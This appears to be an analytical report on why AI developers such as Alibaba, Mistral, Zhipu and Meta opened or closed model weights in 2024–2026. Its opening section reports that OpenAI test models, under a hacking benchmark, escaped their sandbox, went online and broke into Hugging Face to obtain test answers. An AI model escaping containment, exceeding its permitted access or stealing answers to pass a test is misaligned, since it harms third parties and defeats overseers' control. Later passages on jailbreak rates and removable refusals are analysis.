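On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and carried out the entire attack without human direction. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It did not yet know which model had powered the attack, but thought it might be an unrestricted open-weight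 model or a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed.

The models belonged to OpenAI, which explained five days later that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced their refusals and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of their abilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it, got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI later attributed much of this to the prototype and called the models' actions unintended.

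The attack did not involve published weights. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, and after the incident the company deactivated and encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. An open-weight model helped with the defence. Hugging Face's investigators first sent records of the attack to hosted models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

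The incident still set off a dispute about open weights. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, open models were widely thought to be three to six months behind closed ones, so people expected that anyone could soon download a model with similar abilities. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and many others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei also opposed a ban. He wanted the government to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

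These companies were arguing about the law, and none of them said it would publish fewer weights because of the incident. OpenAI did slow its research. Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company paused model testing for two weeks and kept some of its largest planned training runs on hold. Z.AI came closest to changing its releases when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. That fits a general worry about hacking, which the incident can only have increased. But Z.AI could have been worried without it, and it eventually published the full weights.

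A government could also stop releases after an incident, even if developers wanted to continue. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials in Beijing could have blocked the strongest Chinese models and evidently judged the risk acceptable. Chinese developers are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to encounter new dangers first, giving Beijing time to react. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model could change their minds, partly because it would damage China's reputation. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help make a dangerous pathogen might also change their minds, though officials could instead require developers to remove hazardous training data and still let them release the weights.

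No such catastrophe has happened. The cases here involve embarrassment, fraud risks and serious abuse of individuals, so they offer little evidence of how developers would react to an attack that killed people or shut down a power grid. They do suggest that smaller incidents rarely end open release. But this evidence would miss a company that quietly cancels its next open model after a scare, because there would be no release to compare.

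### Biology: restriction before any incident

Two developers of biological models cut back what they published even though nobody had misused their earlier work. Their models learn from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text. A model that can help design a medicine might also help design a toxin or a virus.

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, announced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024. It published the weights of the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, for non-commercial use, but kept the largest, with 98 billion, on its own servers. It also removed viral proteins and those of certain dangerous organisms from the open version's training data.

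EvolutionaryScale had both safety and commercial reasons to keep the largest ESM3 model private. It announced $142 million in funding at the same time and sold access to its bigger models, so it would have had good reason to withhold them even if they posed no biological risk. The filtering of the free model is better evidence of real concern about safety, because it made that model worse at some legitimate research and had no obvious commercial benefit.

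No such commercial explanation applies to the limits on Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released in February 2025 with collaborators at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere. The developers published everything, including the weights of the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters. But they left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) out of the training data. Their tests showed that Evo 2 handled these viruses poorly, as they had intended. They had made the same exclusion for the first Evo model, so it was a standing policy rather than a reaction to events.

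In late 2025 biosecurity researchers trained Evo 2 further on some of the excluded material and recovered part of the lost ability. Doing this requires data, computing power and some expertise, so it is harder than switching off a filter. The Arc Institute got that protection without withholding any weights, but it had to decide on the exclusion before training began. Microsoft no longer had that option with VibeVoice when it learned of the misuse.

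## Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral: flagship models kept closed for revenue

Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral each published the weights of lesser models but kept their flagships closed and sold hosted access to them. No known accident or scandal prompted this. Revenue is the obvious motive, because customers will pay for a good model they can't get elsewhere. All three later published the weights of a flagship, Zhipu in July 2025, Mistral in December 2025 and Alibaba in August 2026. These releases are harder to explain, since the companies still wanted revenue.

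### Alibaba's Qwen flagships

In April 2025 Alibaba published Qwen3 in eight sizes, the largest with 235 billion weights. Alibaba Cloud said people had by then downloaded Qwen models more than 300 million times and built over 100,000 variants.

Alibaba had also started a second line of models that January. It offered these "Max" models only through its API and chat app, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Qwen3-Max followed in September 2025 with a trillion weights, more than four times as many as the largest open Qwen3. Jordamøn (2026) says Alibaba's closures began with this model, but *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* describes the earlier Max models as closed too.

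| Qwen version | Alibaba's top model | How Alibaba offered it | Open models in the same series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Hosted only | Up to 235 billion weights |
| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Hosted only | Up to 397 billion |
| Qwen3.6, from April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Hosted only | 27 billion and 35 billion |
| Qwen3.8, August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Hosted, plus weights for a text-only version | 27 billion |

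Alibaba's largest open Qwen3.5 model was still very large, at 397 billion weights, although Paul's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.5 with open-weight 397B model and broader language support* calls the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus the flagship. With Qwen3.6, the open models shrank to less than a tenth of that size, so Alibaba was now withholding the middle of its range as well as the top.

Jordamøn counted three closed Alibaba releases in three days around the start of April 2026. One was Qwen3.5-Omni, although Alibaba had published the weights of its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni. The company also started charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Its next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed.

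Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld its best Qwen3.6 model for business reasons. He infers this from Alibaba's position in the market and does not cite anyone at the company.

### The dispute of January 2026

The evidence from inside Alibaba is limited. In a note to their August 2026 article, Cheung and Wang cite a 30 January report by the Chinese news outlet The Paper about a disagreement at the company that month. The technical team reportedly wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang add that the disagreement "may have contributed" to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

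The disagreement is plausible because it fits what Alibaba later published and sold, but the account of it rests on a single news report that Cheung and Wang relay. The evidence linking it to Zhou's departure is much weaker. Cheung and Wang describe the link as a possibility, cite no statement from Zhou and don't say when Zhou left. If Zhou left after 30 January, The Paper's report can't have linked the disagreement to the departure.

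The Max line was already a year old that January, so whatever happened then did not start the closures. Alibaba still published its 397-billion-weight model in February, so the managers did not get their way at once. The report is mainly useful as a sign that people at Alibaba saw open weights and API revenue as competing aims.

### Why a cloud company's incentives differ

When Alibaba releases a model's weights, any rival cloud provider can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Customers may then buy storage and databases from the rival too. A flagship model that runs only on Alibaba's computers gives customers a reason to come to Alibaba. Webster points out that the company has the hardware to serve them and other services to sell them.

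A start-up without data centres loses fewer sales by publishing its weights than Alibaba does. Meinhardt and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) lack large computing infrastructure of their own and work with clients on whichever cloud the client prefers. DeepSeek reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built its models into their systems. DeepSeek would have struggled to serve all its potential users itself, so it could not have made some of the hosting sales it gave up. A start-up also needs the publicity from an open release more than Alibaba does, to attract investors and staff.

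Owning a cloud business doesn't by itself determine whether a company releases its weights, though. Small free models still bring customers to Alibaba, which is presumably why it never stopped publishing them. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. A company with a cloud business gives up more revenue when it opens a flagship, but it can also lose business to strong open rivals if it keeps the flagship closed.

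### Why Alibaba reopened with Qwen3.8

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and promised to publish its weights "soon". The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba was partly trying to disrupt Moonshot's momentum. Moonshot was using the time before it released the weights to turn interest in K3 into paying customers, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

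Alibaba could have quickly decided to publish Qwen3.8-Max in response to Kimi K3, but it must have started building the model earlier, because training 2.4 trillion weights takes more than a few days. Alibaba (2026) opened the API on 3 August and scheduled the weights for the following week. They were on Hugging Face by 8 August, according to *Qwen 3.8*, a running set of notes on the model.

By then Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, had lost much of its value, because anyone could download a better model, Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of useful work into a single score, on which Kimi K3 got 60 and Qwen3.7-Max got 47. The new Qwen3.8-Max got 58, so if Alibaba had kept it closed, the company would still have been charging for access to a model that scored lower than a free one.

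Alibaba reserved some capabilities for the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, which accepts images and video and can take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. The downloadable version handles only text and has a shorter limit. Its licence also requires companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from coding assistants built on it, to negotiate separate terms, which Webster describes as Alibaba seeking a share of their revenue. This lets Alibaba charge the large hosts that might otherwise take its customers.

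It is less clear that Alibaba was losing users. While it kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns having the best open model, which must have hurt Alibaba's reputation among developers. But the small Qwen models that most people can run had stayed free. State pressure can't easily explain the return to open releases either, since Cheung and Wang report that Chinese officials had recently met Alibaba to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Kimi K3 is the most likely trigger, and the new licence made the decision easier.

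### Zhipu and the example of DeepSeek's R1

Zhipu began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2024 it kept its flagship closed while publishing other models, including CodeGeeX4, a programming model.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Meinhardt and colleagues note that users liked R1 because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where other models were better. R1 also quickly made DeepSeek famous. Investors were alarmed by how little computing power it seemed to need, and the chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company in American history.

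Six months later, on 28 July, Zhipu published GLM-4.5, a flagship with 355 billion weights. It chose the permissive MIT licence.

Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product, connected the two releases in a ChinaTalk interview that November, which Cheung and Wang quote. Li said R1 had changed the minds of the company's leaders by showing that a developer could become "really famous" for an open model and still earn something from its API and other partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said. Li added that American customers did not trust a Chinese company enough to send data to its servers ("people just don't accept your API"), so Zhipu could reach them only by giving them the weights.

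Distrust of Chinese servers predated 2025 and would have been an equally good reason for Zhipu to publish its flagship in 2024, when it kept the model closed. Distrust therefore contributed to the change, but R1 was the likely trigger. Li's account calls for some caution because Li was speaking ten months after R1 and had a product to promote. But a company inventing a flattering story would probably not say it had copied a competitor to become famous.

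The release of R1 was better evidence that open weights bring fame than that they bring profit. DeepSeek could afford to give away its best models because its money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. Releasing a flagship model's weights was riskier for Zhipu, which depended on outside investors and was planning to list its shares. Other companies can offer an openly released model to their own customers. In its *Models Overview*, for example, Mistral offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 alongside its own models. Under license terms like those of GLM-4.5, a host owes the developer nothing for doing so.

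Baidu and OpenAI also turned to open weights that summer. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute Baidu's reversal to competition from successful permissively licensed models, which would include Qwen as well as R1.

After R1, Alibaba kept its Max line closed for another year and a half, and ByteDance didn't open Doubao. R1 seems to have mattered most to developers who needed attention. Alibaba already had plenty, and it had a cloud business to protect.

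### Mistral's closed and open flagships

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company became known that year for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Its release policy has changed direction several times since.

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Hosted, no public weights |
| July 2024 | Large 2 | Weights for research and other non-commercial use |
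| May 2025 | Medium 3 | No public weights; businesses could install it on their own premises |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | Weights under a modified MIT licence |
| October 2026 | Large 4 | Weights, but companies that sell model hosting need a separate licence |

Mistral announced its first closed flagship, Mistral Large, together with a partnership that put the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Mistral was ten months old and needed customers, which Microsoft already had. Both companies would have had less to sell if Mistral had released the weights for free.

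Mistral's terms for Large 2 were a compromise that got researchers' attention and still let the company charge anybody who made money from the model. Large 2 came out the day after Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model, which businesses could use for free. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, considered Mistral's terms less open than Meta's because commercial users had to go through the paid API. Businesses could also buy a commercial licence. Mistral's research licence let people modify the model and share the result if they marked their changes prominently.

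According to *Mistral AI*, an encyclopedia entry, in October 2024 the company published the weights of its larger Ministral model, with 8 billion weights, under the research licence but kept the smaller, 3-billion version closed. Small models suit phones and other devices, so Mistral may have kept that version closed because it thought manufacturers would buy it. Worry about dangerous capabilities is an unlikely reason, since the smaller model was almost certainly the weaker one.

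In 2025, Mistral gave some models away and charged for others. It kept Medium 3 closed, and Contrary Research's *Mistral AI* describes a similar split between the company's first reasoning models, released that June. Mistral made the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small free under the Apache 2.0 license but kept Magistral Medium, which was built on Medium 3, closed.

Mistral had kept its flagship model closed, but on 2 December 2025 it released the 675 billion weights of its new flagship, Large 3. The licence was among the least restrictive available and let even rival cloud providers sell the model without paying Mistral.

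Competition from China is the most likely reason that Mistral released Large 3 as an open model. In September 2025, 63% of the new model variants uploaded to Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Two days after Large 3's release, Meinhardt and colleagues looked up the 25 highest-rated open models on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. Only Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were not Chinese. A closed Mistral flagship would have had to compete with both stronger American models and free Chinese ones. As an open model, it could be the obvious choice for a buyer who wanted to run a model privately and didn't want a Chinese one.

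heise online's *Mistral AI* reports that the Medium line followed in April 2026 with Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion weights and can run on four graphics chips. Its modified MIT licence was less permissive than Apache 2.0. An earlier Mistral licence with the same name, the *Modified MIT License* (2025), excludes any company with monthly revenue above $20 million.

### Has Mistral kept its pledge?

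In June 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, pledged to publish the company's coming models. The main test so far is Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. Mistral offered a preview through its API on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, so it has kept the pledge for its flagship.

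rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists three Mistral products without public weights: Codestral for programming, Embed for search and Moderation for screening text. The site is not a strong source, and a January 2025 version of Codestral was already closed, so this doesn't show that Mistral has broken Mensch's promise about future models. A new closed Codestral might break it, depending on whether Mensch meant every model or only the main ones.

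Mistral Large 4's weights come with more conditions than Large 3's. The German news site KIberblick explains in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that anyone may use, alter and share the model unless they or an affiliated company sell access to hosted models. Companies in that position need Mistral's permission for any commercial use, however small their revenue. A manufacturer can build Large 4 into its document search for free, but a small European hosting firm has to negotiate. The licence does not specify how much control a product can give its users before it counts as hosting.

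Mistral is now partly a cloud company, which helps explain this exception. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres and serves the model from there. It therefore has some of Alibaba's reasons to stop other cloud companies from selling its flagship, and it chose a similar solution.

In the three weeks before releasing Large 4, Mistral gave security companies, selected partners and state authorities a less restricted version to attack. It found that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems and said it would strengthen the safeguards over the following months, but it still published the weights. Mistral reports that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, slightly more than the preview, but refusals give little protection once the weights are public. Mistral had announced the release date before testing was finished,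 so only a very bad result would have changed its plans.

### Customers who fear losing access

Mensch gave a political reason for publishing Large 4. He called open release essential so that advanced AI "does not end up concentrated in the hands of a few actors" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4, providing sovereign control*). He may well believe this, but the same argument applied in May 2025, when Mistral kept Medium 3 closed.

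Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, gave a more commercial reason for releasing weights. He told Nolan (2026) that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in banking, manufacturing and healthcare (*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). In June 2026 Anthropic had taken two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from customers for almost three weeks because of an American export-control order. Once weights are public, Stock argued, "it's impossible to cut off access" in this way.

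Stock was selling a product, but the suspension was real and happened in the same month as Mensch's pledge. The suspension may have prompted the pledge or made it more attractive to customers, but it can't explain why Mistral returned to open releases, because Large 3 and Medium 3.5 were already out.

Customers who want control do not necessarily need public weights. Mistral had let businesses run Medium 3, a closed model, on their own machines under contract, which also protects them from a sudden loss of service. With public weights, a buyer can also test the model before paying and keep using it if Mistral goes bankrupt or changes hands. Still, customers' wish for control explains why Mistral offered private installation better than it explains why the company released weights to everyone.

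The price of Large 4 suggests that Mistral was under considerable pressure from open rivals. Nolan reports that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. KIberblick found that by the time Mistral released the weights, it had cut its API price roughly in half, from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens. Mistral's licence kept other hosts from offering Large 4 at a lower price, but they could still undercut Mistral with DeepSeek's models.

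### Opening a flagship from behind

Alibaba and Mistral released the weights of their flagship models when a better open model was already available. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored two points below Kimi K3. In October, on a newer and harder version of the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral's Large 4 scored 26, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each scored 32. The best closed model scored 59. Mistral could reasonably claim to lead open models in programming, but not overall. A company in this position gives up less by releasing its weights, because customers who want a stronger model for free can already get one.

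Z.ai has gone further than Alibaba and Mistral, and since 2025 has repeatedly released models that took the overall lead among open ones. This fits the idea that a start-up that needs others to host its models has more reason to release them than a company that wants to host them itself. Neither Alibaba nor Mistral has had a flagship that was clearly the world's best open model since they resumed releasing flagship weights, so neither has yet had to decide whether to release one.

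## Meta: from Llama to a closed Muse Spark and back

Meta published the weights of its main Llama models from July 2023 to April 2025. A year later it launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model, and six months after that it released the weights of an updated version. Meta's chief AI officer said the company had kept Muse Spark closed because of the dangers it posed, especially in biology. Meta also published many of its test results, so outsiders can compare that explanation with its later decision to release the weights.

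### Zuckerberg's case for Llama

Mark Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open release in July 2024, in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1. He argued that developers wanted models they could alter and run privately on their own data. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a rival's closed system the way its phone apps depended on Apple's. And he thought Meta could afford to give models away. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes him as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for a company that sells access to models.

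Zuckerberg never promised to release every model openly. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities had changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. His commercial argument for open release also applied only while Meta did not sell access to its models, and Meta later began selling access.

### Llama 4, Behemoth and a new laboratory

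Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Critics widely panned them, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta later admitted that some of its published scores came from specially tuned versions that it never released.

Meta had also announced Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model with nearly two trillion weights, while still training it. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta never released it. Since the reported problem was quality, the failure to release it looks more like a product failure than a retreat from open release.

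In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and Zuckerberg offered researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

In July The New York Times reported that senior people in the new unit had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta said it would continue to train both open and closed models. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that serves individuals. He wrote that its benefits should be shared widely but that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

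Meta says it spent the nine months before Muse Spark's launch rebuilding how it trains models, which means the work began in about July 2025. People at Meta were therefore discussing a closed flagship before they had a Muse Spark model to test for biological risk.

### The closed launch of Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta made Muse Spark available in its Meta AI app and on its website, and gave selected partners a private preview of an API. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which outside developers could use. Muse Spark was competitive with the leading closed models but did not beat them overall, and *Life After Llama* notes that it was weaker at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

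Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Investors did not seem to mind that the model was closed, though they may have been responding more to its quality than to how Meta released it.

Meta did not announce an end to open release. On the day Muse Spark launched, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside the Muse models, but it has not released a successor to Llama 4 under the Llama name.

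Meta's technical announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), summarised the company's safety tests and concluded that the model was within safe margins "given its deployment context". But it did not say the weights were withheld because the model was dangerous.

### Biological risk as the reason

Wang gave that reason two months later, in a June interview with Bloomberg. *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* (telecomlive.in) quotes him saying that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training". He named biology in particular and said that, as their models grew, other laboratories were running into the same problem.

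Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports much of this. Meta's staff could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so they classed it as "high risk" in that area. Meta's rules allowed them to launch such a model only after safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Muse Spark scored 87.3 on a test about laboratory procedures, ten points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but only 46.2 on using biological design tools, where GPT-5.4 scored 58.5.

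Meta's safeguards included training the model to refuse, detecting people who kept trying to misuse it, and monitoring suspicious users over longer periods. The detection and monitoring would not protect a downloaded copy. In one test the model refused 98% of dangerous biology requests, but Meta ran that test on the complete hosted system. In tests of the model by itself, an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

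These results gave Meta a good reason to keep Muse Spark on its own servers, at least until it had done more safety training. They are weaker evidence that releasing the weights would have added much danger, because Meta also tested three unnamed open-weight models on the hardest steps in making and using such weapons.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
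| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out the practical steps | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Muse Spark had a clear lead only in chemistry. In biology, the area Wang emphasised, people could already download a model that did slightly better. The marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark may therefore have been small in biology, although three tests are too few to settle this and the other two open models scored far lower. Meta's framework is based mainly on what the model itself could help someone do, and by that standard the "high risk" label was reasonable.

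Wang also said that testing had raised "a number of risks". The April report puts only chemistry and biology in the "high risk" class and rates hacking and loss of control as "moderate or lower". Both statements can be true, because Wang was talking about early training and the report covers the finished model.

### Revenue, spending and new leadership

Meta was also starting to sell access to its models. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark* said at the launch that Meta was expected to offer a wider paid API later. Meta opened a public preview of the API on 9 July, together with Muse Spark 1.1. In September it launched a personal agent, also called Muse, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the subscriptions would help cover computing costs and that most people would need only the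 free tier.

These sales were probably small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that Kahn reports Meta had committed to computing infrastructure. Meta had almost no API customers in April 2026, so it can't have closed the model to protect existing sales, though it could have done so to protect future ones. It also had new training methods to protect, which it said could produce a model as capable as its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Rivals can learn something about a model's design from its weights.

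The new leadership explains less of the change than the timing suggests. Wang arrived less than a year before Meta launched its first closed flagship, but he and Zuckerberg were also in charge when Meta returned to open weights four months later. They seem to have decided model by model, as Zuckerberg had said they would in July 2025.

Meta would probably have launched Muse Spark as a closed model even if the biology tests had gone well. It had been considering a closed flagship since July 2025, before it had the test results, and it wanted a return on a very expensive rebuilding effort. The results made it much harder to publish the weights soon afterwards, and they alone may have been enough to stop an immediate open release.

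### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

| Date | Model | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Hosted, with a private API preview |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted, with a public API preview |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted, with no decision on the weights |
| By 12 October | Muse Wonder | Hosted |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights under Meta's own licence |
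| 9 November | Muse Ember | Hosted, sold through the API |

Meta's safety findings became more worrying before it returned to open weights. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could no longer rule out "high risk" in hacking, as well as in chemistry and biology, before safeguards were applied. A month later, Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2.

It made that promise on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer. Glimmer has 30 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as suited to private use on a person's own machine. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Glimmer alone would have been a modest return to open release, but the promise about 1.2 was a much bigger step because 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta then had on the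 market, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026).

On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. This fits awkwardly with Wang's explanation from June. Zuckerberg later applied the argument to hacking, saying that if one AI can break into systems, everyone should have an AI to strengthen their own systems. That is plausible for software, because defenders can use the same tool to find and fix flaws. It is less convincing for biology, where an attacker may only need to make a pathogen, while defenders have to develop, test and distribute a treatment.

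*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, but Meta took more than nine. During that time it launched two stronger models. The first was Muse Spark 1.3, released on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not decided whether to publish its weights. By 12 October Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish that model's weights.

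Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion weights. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which makes it quicker to run. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers connected to each other. People can download it from Hugging Face and several cloud services, and other companies host it. Its licence requires large businesses to negotiate separate terms.

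The announcement does not give the model a version number. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it is probably 1.2 with extra safety training, because Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2, and the test scores fit. The file name of the announcement's preview image contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", which leaves little doubt about the version.

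### Did added safeguards allow the release?

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training so that it would resist misuse on its own. Meta says the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. These steps are roughly what a company would take if it had withheld a model over safety concerns and later wanted to open it, so they count in favour of Wang's explanation.

The extra training is a limited safeguard, though, because fine-tuning can remove refusals. Meta's announcement mentions no worst-case fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It links to detailed results on the model's Hugging Face page but says a full evaluation report would be available soon. The Hugging Face page recommends that people add their own protections when using the model in a product.

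Lambert estimates that the safety training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point. If the lack of such training was the main obstacle to an open release, Meta could presumably have added it to the first Muse Spark in the spring. Meta may have needed time to develop the training, or it may not have wanted to release the weights then. The added safeguards explain how Meta could approve an open release under its own rules, but not why it began to want one in the summer.

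### Did Meta open the model because it was old?

By 15 October Meta had at least two better models than Muse Spark 1.2. Meta gave up less by publishing it then than it would have in August, because customers who wanted the strongest Meta model still had to come to Meta. After the release, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

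But Meta had promised to publish 1.2 while it was still the company's best model on the market, so the model's age can't explain the August decision unless Meta already knew how soon 1.3 and Wonder would be ready. It probably had a good idea, since it launched 1.3 only three weeks later. Even so, a company only loses less by giving away an older model, and Meta also needed a reason to give it away.

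### Chinese competition

The most likely reason is competition from Chinese open models. Zuckerberg's essay appeared less than four weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and within days of Alibaba publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Nolan writes that Zuckerberg presented open release as critical to challenging Chinese models, and quotes his goal for American open models to be "the best globally".

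Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed in April 2026 even though Chinese companies had long been publishing the strongest open models. But the Chinese models were much better by the summer. Lambert dates the change to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, when he thinks open models became able to handle open-ended agent work. Companies that build on or host open models then had a much stronger alternative to Meta's ageing Llama 4.

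Lambert places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without it and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He has also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and ability. Meta could therefore still win many customers with a model in third place, as Mistral had hoped to do in Europe.

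Meta published a model that was behind the best Chinese ones, but did not commit to publishing version 1.3, which Wang said was ahead of every Chinese model then available. Alibaba and Mistral followed the same pattern.

A company worried about marginal risk might make the same choice. Meta has not said that it reasons this way, but it compared Muse Spark with open models in its April report. The best evidence would be Meta's response to a Chinese release that overtook 1.3. If Meta still withheld the weights, neither marginal risk nor the loss of an advantage over other open models would explain its decision well.

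### American politics

US politics is another possible cause. In July 2026, during the dispute over banning open weights, Zuckerberg argued for open American models in The Wall Street Journal. In his August essay, he also asked the US government for measures that would help Meta. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States and its allies to build energy capacity faster and objected to treating distillation as harmful.

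These requests are more persuasive from a company that publishes models itself. Nolan similarly says that open release gives Meta a political argument for public and government support. Still, there is no sign that officials offered Meta anything in return. The White House had already encouraged American open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but Meta still closed Muse Spark nine months later. If Meta only wanted to make a political point, Muse Glimmer would probably have been enough.

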